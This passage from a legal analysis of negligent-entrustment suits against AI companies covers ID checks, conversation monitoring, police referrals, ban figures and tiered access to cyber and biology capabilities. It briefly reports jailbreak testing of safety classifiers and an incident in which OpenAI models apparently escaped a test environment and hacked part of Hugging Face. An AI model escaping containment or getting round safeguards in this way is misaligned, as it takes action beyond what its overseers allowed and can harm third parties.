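Joshi expects OpenAI to rely on the statute, which the complaint misnumbers as § 203, and gives two reasons why it should not apply. The first is that ChatGPT actively communicates with users and performs analysis, while the statute protects passive stores of other people's information. Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University* describes this as treating ChatGPT less like a platform and more like a consumer product. The second reason is that OpenAI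 is responsible for creating the information it uses to train ChatGPT. This is poorly put, because other people wrote much of the text that language models learn from. Joshi would do better to argue that OpenAI's model wrote the answers Ikner received, since the statute's definition covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information.

The entrustment count gives Joshi a further argument against a Section 230 defence, because it is based on OpenAI letting Ikner keep his account and does not require any answer to have been wrongful. A social network could reply that deciding who may post is part of publishing. That reply would work poorly for OpenAI because, although Ikner wrote his own messages, OpenAI did not publish them to anyone and nobody was hurt by reading them. Joshi uses them only to prove what the company knew. Section 230 therefore looks like a weak defence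 to this count.

### Free speech

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. It limits the damages courts can award for speech as well as the laws legislatures can pass. But a First Amendment defense is hard to combine with a Section 230 defense, since a company that calls ChatGPT's answers its own protected speech can't easily argue that somebody else provided them.

Joshi's argument that she is suing over conduct is strongest for the entrustment count. A shop that sells a rifle to a man it knows is planning a murder does wrong even if everything its clerk tells him is true. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's wrong was continuing to serve Ikner, and the court would not have to decide whether any particular answer was unlawful.

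The difficulty is that access to ChatGPT is access to text. Suppose a librarian lends a book about guns to a man who has frightened the staff, and he then shoots someone. The victim's family could describe their claim as being about the loan, but the book contributed to the shooting only through what he read in it, so a court would still have to ask whether the Constitution allows damages for supplying a lawful book.

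Joshi faces a similar problem in proving causation. To show that the account contributed to her husband's death, she has to rely on ChatGPT's answers to Ikner, because access alone doesn't explain how the account helped him. But the more she relies on the content of those answers, the more her claim looks like one for damages over speech.

A court might also worry that liability could lead companies to close the accounts of people who ask alarming but lawful questions, such as crime novelists, history students and people frightened of guns. The knowledge requirement reduces this risk if a court applies it strictly. A claim limited to users whom a company's own staff had identified as dangerous, as the plaintiffs say happened before Tumbler Ridge, would burden much less speech than a duty to search everyone's conversations for signs of violence.

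## Identity checks and account monitoring on general AI services

An AI company can learn that a user is dangerous by checking who the user is or by watching what the user does. The large providers ask only some customers for proof of identity, usually before giving them access to a particular model or feature. They monitor conversations much more widely.

### Who has to show ID

OpenAI began verifying API customers in April 2025 with a status called Verified Organization, which unlocked its advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The research firm Forrester expected the reasons to include blocking malicious developers and tying each developer to a single organisation (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*).

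The company has since extended the system. Under *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask for verification before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes. A business gives its legal name, its address and accurate information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI, and may also have to supply a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and screen the business for risk. An individual needs an original government ID, such as a passport, and sometimes has to take a selfie. A thread on the company's developer forum, *Callback from Persona ID check does not reach OpenAI, or get registered*, shows that an outside firm, Persona, has run the ID check. Customers who fail keep their existing access but usually go without the new model or feature.

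Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, a privacy policy in force since 8 July covers its Free, Pro and Max consumer accounts. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask for ID when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. The user needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their name, address and registration number. Persona collects and holds the images, but Anthropic decides how long to keep them and can view them when it reviews an appeal. Anthropic does not explain what happens to someone who refuses, but they would presumably lose at least the capability that prompted the request.

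Google usually ties its Gemini models to a Google account, and paid API use to a billing account. Google therefore has an email address, often a telephone number and, for paying customers, a payment method. These details are weaker proof of identity than a passport, although an account that someone has used for years may help Google recognise them.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes its ID check as a condition of opening an ordinary chat account, so many users can probably still sign up without showing ID. A passport is also little evidence of whether its holder is dangerous, and AI companies have no equivalent of the records used in a gun dealer's background check.

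ID checks are more useful for recognising people a company has already banned. OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned customer to verify again. But this works only if the company knew who held the first account. If it had only an email address, it would have nothing to compare a new passport with.

### From an automated flag to a ban

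OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Software scans what users write and how they behave, using tools such as blocklists, reasoning models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). OpenAI says it has also improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several. The FSU complaint alleges that Ikner's messages formed such a pattern.

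When the software flags something, trained employees read the conversation in context and look for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules or send the case for a more detailed review.

If the reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to cut off the user immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

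OpenAI had a system for detecting returning users before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but it missed the shooter's second account, as O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, admitted in a February letter to Canada's AI minister. The letter complicates the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI simply let banned users register again. But O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI discovered the second account after the shooter's name became public. If the company found the account by searching for her name, and the first account had the same name, it may have had enough information to connect the two earlier. O'Leary did not explain how OpenAI connected them.

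Users and outsiders can also report problems, as Jane Doe did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* tested how the company handles reports of harmful content. Twenty reports are a small sample, and reporting bad content is different from reporting a dangerous person. Still, a company that ignores reports could miss the kind of warning that gave Delana a case against the gun shop.

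### When OpenAI calls the police

According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI's moderators in 2025 reviewed conversations in which a user seemed to want to hurt someone, and the company might contact the police if they found an imminent threat. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Doe's law firm, Edelson, quotes the threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI decided in June 2025 that the future Tumbler Ridge shooter's account did not meet this threshold.

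OpenAI still refers to an "imminent and credible" risk but now accepts less explicit evidence of one. It may report a user who has not discussed a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

OpenAI seems to have started work on some of these changes before the shooting. In a letter sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on its criteria "several months ago". She did not mention rechecking older bans under the new criteria. Such a recheck might have led OpenAI to report the shooter in time.

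OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not give an earlier figure for comparison or say how many had led to arrests or charges. It has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any particular statistics.

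One referral in Florida appears to have worked well. *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes a Goldman Sachs analyst who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He planned to wait outside her gym with flowers and shoot her if she would not take him back. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, and its staff reviewed them. The company told the FBI, which passed the records to the local sheriff's office about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared the records with text messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

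Rijo describes a less clear case in Brazil, where a farmer was accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He denies guilt and was released with an electronic bracelet after 54 days in custody. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators may have lacked important context, because the replies could show whether he was asking for practical help or writing a story.

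Anthropic also reports users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two such reports within six weeks, one over an alleged threat against the company's chief executive, and criticises Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for reporting.

### Bans, appeals and fraudulent accounts

Anthropic publishes its ban figures every six months. The figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, 2026). The figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign for fairer appeals, which took them from Anthropic's website.

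| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Part of the increase may be due to counting more kinds of violations, because Anthropic's 2026 page mentions its terms of service and regional restrictions, while its earlier pages mention only its usage policy. The totals also do not separate bans for violence from bans for spam or fraud, so they are a poor measure of how many dangerous people Anthropic found.

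The appeals also don't show how often Anthropic bans people by mistake, because only about 3.5 percent of the bans in early 2026 led to one. Someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an honest user may give up. But Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, which suggests that restoring an account is fairly routine. If OpenAI's numbers are comparable, it could argue that restoring the account in the *Doe* case was also fairly routine, though that would not excuse a careless review of a weapons flag.

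Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies allegedly wanted the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers, which spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

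Anthropic linked the accounts through evidence such as internet addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and it caught the MiniMax operation while that was still under way. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could use this to argue that an AI company can recognise connected accounts even when someone tries to hide the link. But one person with a new email address does not leave the kind of pattern that thousands of accounts making similar requests do.

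Anthropic disclosed the fraud before it introduced ID checks in April, so the disclosure is not evidence that those checks fail. The company responded to the fraud by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups. In the OpenAI forum thread *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, one user objects that anyone can get someone else to pass an ID check for them, so the checks mainly burden honest developers. The objection is stronger for a single attacker, who needs only one other person's help, than for a large network. If each ID can verify only one account, a reseller with 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 IDs.

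### How much a flag proves

Suppose, hypothetically, that a service has one billion users and 1,000 of them are planning violence. Its classifier catches 90 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones, and misses 100 dangerous users. The share of flags that are right is:

900 / (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%

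Harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by about a million to one, so more than 99 percent of the users the classifier flags are harmless, even though it is rarely wrong about any one person.

A flag alone is therefore weak evidence that a user is "likely" to hurt someone, the standard in § 390 of the Restatement. It is still a good reason to read the conversation, because it raises the chance that the user is dangerous from one in a million to about one in 112.

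Human review could make the evidence much stronger. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 percent of true flags and mistakenly confirm 1 percent of false ones. They would confirm flags on 720 dangerous users and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 42 percent of confirmed flags would be right. A company that keeps serving someone after reviewers confirm a flag is in a much worse legal position than one whose software has raised an alert that nobody has read yet.

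If a court counted an unread alert as knowledge, it could limit that knowledge to what the company would have learned by reviewing the alert promptly. The company would then have reason to know of the danger if the alert had flagged a detailed plan to attack a school, but a flagged scene from a crime novel would prove almost nothing.

The cost of prompt review depends on whether the error rate is per user or per conversation. At ten minutes each, the flags in this example would take about 17,000 hours to read, or a year's work for eight or nine people, which a company with a billion users could easily afford. But if the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of conversations, and each user had 100 conversations a year, there would be about ten million false flags a year. Reading them would take more than 800 full-time reviewers.

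How sure a company needs to be also depends on what it plans to do. Ending one chat barely inconveniences a harmless user, so it can be reasonable even if most flags are wrong. Closing an account people rely on for work is more serious, and calling the police can lead to an arrest. If the company reported every flagged user in this example to the police, it would report about 111 harmless people for every dangerous one.

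Known child abuse images are easier to identify than plans for violence. Hash matching compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of these images, and a match leaves little doubt about what the user uploaded, whereas a violence classifier has to infer what someone intends to do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 child safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, and 12,614 of them came from hash matching. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the same centre over the same period.

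### Privacy and exclusion

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and employees of a company that monitors conversations may read some of them. 虎嗅网 raises the concern that users who know this will censor themselves, so that someone with violent thoughts might stop discussing them and never be advised to get help. It also objects that American law lets companies disclose users' conversations in an emergency but sets no specific safety standards, so the companies decide when to disclose them.

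OpenAI replies that its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. Those rules reduce the risk of leaks but do not address the complaint about outside oversight. OpenAI is also under pressure to do more. *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (ABC News, 3 December 2026) reported that a coalition of state and local prosecutors had urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against people planning gun violence.

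ID checks raise a different privacy problem because people can't easily replace their faces as they can a stolen password. Gadget Review reports that Persona collects templates of users' facial geometry, which count as biometric data. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some Claude users worried about what would happen to their stored data. Anthropic says it collects only the minimum it needs, does not train its models on the data and does not share it for marketing. It also says Persona encrypts the data and may use it only for verification and fraud prevention. These limits are sensible, but a breach at Persona could still expose the images.

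The checks can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. In the forum post *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer describes trying to verify with a Taiwanese national ID. The ID was in Chinese and the OpenAI account was in English, so the system reported a mismatch and blocked the developer from trying again with a passport. In another thread, *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asks whether OpenAI accepts Russian IDs, and whether holding one disqualifies someone who lives outside Russia.

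OpenAI mainly responds that people who fail verification can keep using the services they already have. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to try a new model, but it does not help a small company whose product depends on that model. OpenAI also says that nobody can manually override a verification result, although a reply in the Persona thread had told a user that support staff could verify an ID by hand. Anthropic gives users several attempts and a form to request help. No AI Lockout argues that a form is not enough and that people who appeal should get a real review and a reason for the decision.

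Companies could protect privacy better by keeping less information, but this would make entrustment claims harder to decide. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes systems that analyse information without showing it to staff, then discard it and keep only narrowly defined signals of abuse. If someone later sued over a flagged user, the company might have a record of the signal but not the conversation that caused it, so neither side could prove how alarming or harmless the conversation was. A court would also have to decide whether the company had deleted the conversation to protect its users or to avoid learning about them, which export regulators would call self-blinding.

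## Tiered access for vetted security and biology researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI ask for more than an ID check from people who want access to their models' strongest hacking or biology capabilities. Applicants may also have to explain what work they do, why they need access and how they will protect it.

### Why the request is not enough

OpenAI gives the example of a user who asked GPT-5.5 to write attack code for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. A security team could use the code to test its fix, and a criminal could use it to attack a website that hasn't been fixed. Nothing in the request showed which kind of user had written it. With its default safeguards, GPT-5.5 blocked the request and pointed the user to OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers.

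Suppose 1,000 people ask for code like this, of whom 950 are defenders and 50 are criminals. If the company answers everyone, 5 percent of the people it helps are criminals. If it answers nobody, all 950 defenders go without. Now suppose it vets them, and admits 80 percent of the defenders and 4 percent of the criminals. Then 760 defenders and two criminals get access, so criminals make up about 0.3 percent of the people it helps, but 190 defenders go without. These numbers are invented, and the benefit depends on criminals finding the checks much harder to pass than defenders do.

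In biology, too, the risk depends partly on the user's expertise, intent and access to laboratory materials, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). The paper suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This complicates vetting, because a biology degree makes an applicant look more legitimate and also makes them better able to misuse what they learn.

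### Anthropic's Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them search their own software for security flaws, and within about two months they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but Anthropic did not list those requirements in the announcement or explain when it would remove a partner.

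In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level capabilities to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched the same day for Glasswing partners, but different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

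Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a biology programme that would give a small number of researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on. Limiting the permission to one subject makes sense because a vaccine researcher's credentials are good evidence that they need help with viruses, but no evidence that they need help breaking into computers.

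The division between Fable and Mythos works only if the classifiers are hard to evade, because a successful jailbreak would give an unvetted user what Glasswing partners needed permission to use. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request). The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

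Anthropic retains data from all Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's platform. This gives Anthropic a view of cloud customers that developers often lack. The company logs each time a person views the data and almost always deletes it on schedule. But if a victim discovers an attack two months later, the conversations that would show what Anthropic could have known may no longer exist.

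### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak Access. OpenAI's guide to it describes these levels:

| Level | Who can have it | What it unlocks |
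|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations, and approved adults with a paid plan | Fewer refusals of defensive work, but only on some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, and fewer refusals on general models, including the flagship GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Red with extra approval | Red customers whom OpenAI approves separately | GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model |

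Individuals must verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device they plug in or tap to sign in. An organisation describes its security work and what it wants the models for, and the person who submits the form must pass a government ID check. OpenAI also considers the risks and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

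Approval does not remove the safeguards from everything a customer does. Someone has to switch Daybreak on, and an organisation can limit it to particular employees and projects. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also come from approved internet addresses.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models respond to advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5 percent with normal safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only through Red, responded to 95.0 percent. A criminal who got into Blue by deception would therefore gain very little help with these tasks, which makes lighter checks for Blue easier to justify. The test measured willingness to respond, so it does not show how much more vetted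 defenders achieved.

OpenAI monitors Daybreak users and can suspend them. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the newest model came with additional identity requirements, more monitoring and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a user requests something high-risk. Most monitoring has to be automatic because some customers generate far more text than people could read. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) a month.

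OpenAI's guide gives no count of the people and organisations OpenAI has admitted. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a partner programme that lets firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike use the models to serve their many clients, who do not get access themselves. Other Daybreak customers may use the models only for their own internal security.

For biology, the security company NeuralTrust reports that OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 include trusted-access programmes for the most sensitive capabilities.

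### Two proposals for sorting access

A company that wants graded access to biology has to decide which questions belong in which grade. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose an answer. Most of them work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They divide biological questions into three sets:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** covers the most dangerous topics, such as how to get hold of live high-risk pathogens or evade the screening of DNA orders. Models should refuse these questions from almost everyone, with a possible exception for thoroughly vetted biosecurity specialists who are testing safeguards.
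- **Biomedical DURC** (dual-use research of concern) covers work such as general methods for engineering viruses. Verified researchers could get answers, but the public could not.
- **Related Biology** covers harmless questions, including general ones about risky subjects. Models should always answer them.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the benchmark's 542 questions. It tests whether a model refuses the 249 questions in the most dangerous set and the 149 in the middle set when a general user asks, and whether it answers the 144 harmless ones. It can therefore identify models that are too strict as well as those that are too lax. Fable 5, which at launch sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, illustrates why both problems matter.

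The right response to the benchmark's 149 middle questions depends on who is asking. The paper recommends verifying researchers but does not measure whether verification keeps dangerous people out. Marshall and colleagues also warn that someone could collect pieces of a dangerous answer from several models with different rules. One company's careful vetting would achieve little if a competitor answered the same questions for anyone.

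*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes tiered access to all AI systems. Anyone could use the first tier, even anonymously, because it would contain only deliberately limited systems for learning. The second tier, for research and development, would require more identification as capability rises. The third tier would contain frontier systems and be open only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes, with full logging and revocable access. Regulators or independent safety institutes would run the scheme instead of the developers.

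A system's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety record. If these indicated different tiers, the highest would apply, so a homework tutor built on a frontier model would still belong in the third tier. This is much stricter than current practice, in which the public can use Fable 5 and OpenAI's flagship models with safeguards. The scheme also sorts whole systems, whereas Anthropic can offer one model on different terms for different subjects. Anthropic's approach seems better for most users, provided that the classifiers work, because someone who wants help with a spreadsheet does not have to prove anything.

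The proposal is conceptual and relies on other people's experiments, including one in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight model for less than $200. That result supports keeping the most capable models on the developer's computers, but it does not show that vetting users would prevent harm or that three tiers are the right number.

### Who gets left out

Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Glasswing had about 200 partners, well under 1 percent of that number. Choosing organisations whose failure would affect the most people is reasonable when places are scarce, but a small clinic's software supplier would rarely qualify. Anthropic planned to reach many more organisations through a separate Cyber Verification Program, which would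 grant access for specific defensive tasks.

Independent researchers have a similar problem at OpenAI. They cannot apply for Red, although a few have it as an exception. Blue does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a freelance security researcher gets less help from OpenAI's flagship model than a consultancy's employee doing the same work. By August, many defenders were already facing high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

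Cost can also exclude people. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* that OpenAI offered $1 billion in credits to cyber defenders, including those who could not afford Daybreak. Credits help a small charity pay for the models, but the charity still has to pass the vetting.

For foreign applicants, nationality or location can matter more than their work. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first limited the GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and told the government who was taking part. A foreign security firm might reasonably hesitate to join on those terms, especially after the June directive that cut off foreign nationals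 from Fable 5.

In August 2026, OpenAI's troubleshooting page for Daybreak said that applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and that support staff could not overrule or explain the result. By contrast, people whose ordinary ChatGPT accounts OpenAI has closed can appeal. There is good reason to keep some explanations vague, since details could teach an attacker how to pass next time, but that reason does not apply to someone who failed because of a badly scanned passport.

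OpenAI also removed some people's Blue access after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

Researchers who get access may have to give up some privacy. In late October, OpenAI told Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing it. Some feared that OpenAI would use their work to train products that competed with their own businesses. Johnson reports that Fouad Matin, the company's safety lead, told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. This would address the complaint about competition, but it would not help a tester whose contract forbids showing a client's security flaws to anyone else.

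### How vetted access can go wrong

Thieves have a strong reason to target approved accounts, because a stolen account comes with its owner's permissions. OpenAI's security keys deal with this fairly well, since a criminal who tricks someone out of a password still lacks the device. But a login with the key shows only that someone has the device, so it would look the same if an employee had lent the key to a friend or started working for a criminal group.

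Insiders are the hardest people for vetting to stop. Chan and colleagues count them as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. A virologist who has worked at a respected laboratory for ten years would pass almost any identity and employment check. If the virologist planned an attack, the company would have to detect it from conversations that might closely resemble the virologist's normal work.

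The fault with OpenAI's Blue verification may have let in people who should have failed, but the company did not say whether this happened. If it did, removing all verified users and asking them to reapply was a sensible precaution, although it was hard on the honest ones.

A model can also do more than an honest user intended. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and code. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Cyber was not involved. No outside customer was responsible, so stricter customer vetting would not have prevented the incident. OpenAI later used a simulation of the incident to train GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits users set.

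A vetted customer could ask an OpenAI model to test one company's network and find that it has attacked another's. The injured company would have a weak negligent entrustment claim against OpenAI, because nothing about the customer was dangerous. It would do better to argue that OpenAI had designed or tested the model carelessly.

### What approval changes in an entrustment case

A company that vets its users learns facts about each applicant before it supplies a restricted model. Those facts can help or hurt the company under the "reason to know" test in § 390 of the Restatement. Suppose an applicant claims to have been hired to test a hospital's network, but the hospital tells OpenAI that it has never heard of them. If OpenAI approved the application anyway and the applicant then attacked the hospital, OpenAI would be in much the same position as the gun shop in *Delana*, which sold a pistol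 to a woman after her mother had warned the shop about her. But if the hospital had confirmed the job and the applicant's passport was genuine, OpenAI's record of those checks would be its best evidence that it had no reason to fear the applicant.

A clean vetting record becomes less useful over time. The Missouri gun shop could not end the case by showing that the buyer had passed a background check, and an AI company probably could not rely on last year's approval if this year's conversations showed an attack in progress. OpenAI's terms require approved organisations to report important changes to what they said in their applications, and to tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect that someone is misusing their access.

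The terms also let OpenAI suspend a customer at its "sole discretion" and without a refund. This helps OpenAI act quickly, but OpenAI then could not easily claim that a contract forced it to keep serving someone dangerous. The clause gives OpenAI the legal right to end access, which is one of the conditions for the later duty in *Casebolt*.

OpenAI's approval of a customer makes supply easier to prove, though it does not legally guarantee that the customer will behave well. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have to argue about an account that software opened automatically, whereas a Daybreak approval is a decision about a named customer, with a date and probably a record of the reasons. If a Red customer used GPT-5.6 Cyber to build an attack, the plaintiff could also support causation with OpenAI's test results, which show that the general model refused nearly all such requests. OpenAI could reply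 that a skilled attacker would have managed with other tools, and for a professional security tester that might well be true.

Even then, § 390's limit to physical harm would exclude an attack that only emptied a bank account.

Under OpenAI's terms, an organisation must reimburse OpenAI if OpenAI owes damages to outsiders because someone used the organisation's access in breach of the programme's rules. The terms do not bind the victim, who can still sue OpenAI, and OpenAI can recover only what the customer is able to pay. A five-person security firm could not cover a serious claim, though a large consultancy probably could.

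OpenAI can also demand extra documents or impose special limits before it lets a particular customer continue. If that customer later caused harm, a jury could infer from these conditions that OpenAI had seen a problem, as with the crane dealer's unusual clause in *Barsness*. The conditions might also show that OpenAI had responded sensibly, but that would depend largely on whether it enforced them.

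The partner programme raises the same problem as API sales, because OpenAI may know the consultancy but not its client. If the client lied about owning the network it wanted tested, OpenAI would have a good argument that it had no reason to know.

Vetting also leaves the company with files on people it rejected, many of whom can keep using its ordinary models. If an applicant failed because they forgot their security key, the rejection is not evidence that they are dangerous. But if reviewers rejected someone because they believed the person was extorting hospitals, the company would still have that information when the person next logged in to an ordinary account.

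## Would access controls set the standard of care?

Some access controls would probably become part of the standard of care for hosted models. A court could well expect a developer to act on warnings about a particular person, make a reasonable effort to keep banned users out, and vet people who want access to its most dangerous capabilities. A court is much less likely to expect a developer to check the passport of everyone who chats with a model. The law's treatment of other suppliers supports this prediction.

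| Supplier | What it must know | Must it look? | Can it watch and revoke? | Can injured strangers sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | That this driver is unfit | Only if a statute says so or something looks wrong | Rarely; a lender can ask for the car back | Yes |
| Guns | That this buyer is likely to misuse the gun | A licensed dealer must run the background check | No, once it has sold the gun | Yes, for entrustment; federal law bars most other suits |
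| Banks | Facts that give reason to suspect a transaction | Yes, at sign-up and afterwards | Yes | Rarely with success |
| Export control | That a forbidden use is highly probable | Once there is a red flag, and sooner for some AI chips | Not after shipping; a cloud provider can | No; the government enforces the rules |
| Hosted models | Unsettled, but probably "reason to know" | No general statute requires it | Yes | They have sued, but no court appears to have ruled on entrustment |

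A company that hosts a model can watch its customers about as closely as a bank can. It has no statute like the ones that protected Enterprise in *Flores*, so a judge or jury would have to decide how much checking was enough.

In a negligent entrustment claim, access controls mainly affect what the company knew about a user. In an ordinary negligence claim, the plaintiff can argue that leaving out a control was itself careless, even if the company knew nothing about that user.

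The official comment to § 19 of the Restatement (Third), which Ramakrishnan quotes, gives developers a good answer to the ordinary negligence claim. The comment calls it "troublesome" to let juries decide as a matter of course whether shops should have screened their customers. Under its approach, judges would first consider, as a question of duty, whether such claims are good policy. But the comment is about ordinary retail sales, after which the seller can't see how the goods are used. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should allow some claims that a developer failed to use readily available monitoring, though perhaps with a high bar. The example is a user who dies by suicide after showing strong signs of distress that such monitoring would have caught.

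### Industry custom

If a judge lets the claim proceed, both sides will probably compare the company with its competitors. Under § 13 of the Restatement (Third), following the custom of others in the same position is evidence of reasonable care, and departing from it in a way that adds risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

The best-known authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio weather forecasts would have persuaded the tugs' masters to take shelter, but neither tug had a working radio. Only one towing company routinely fitted radios, so the tugs' owner had done what most of the trade did. The owner still lost, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

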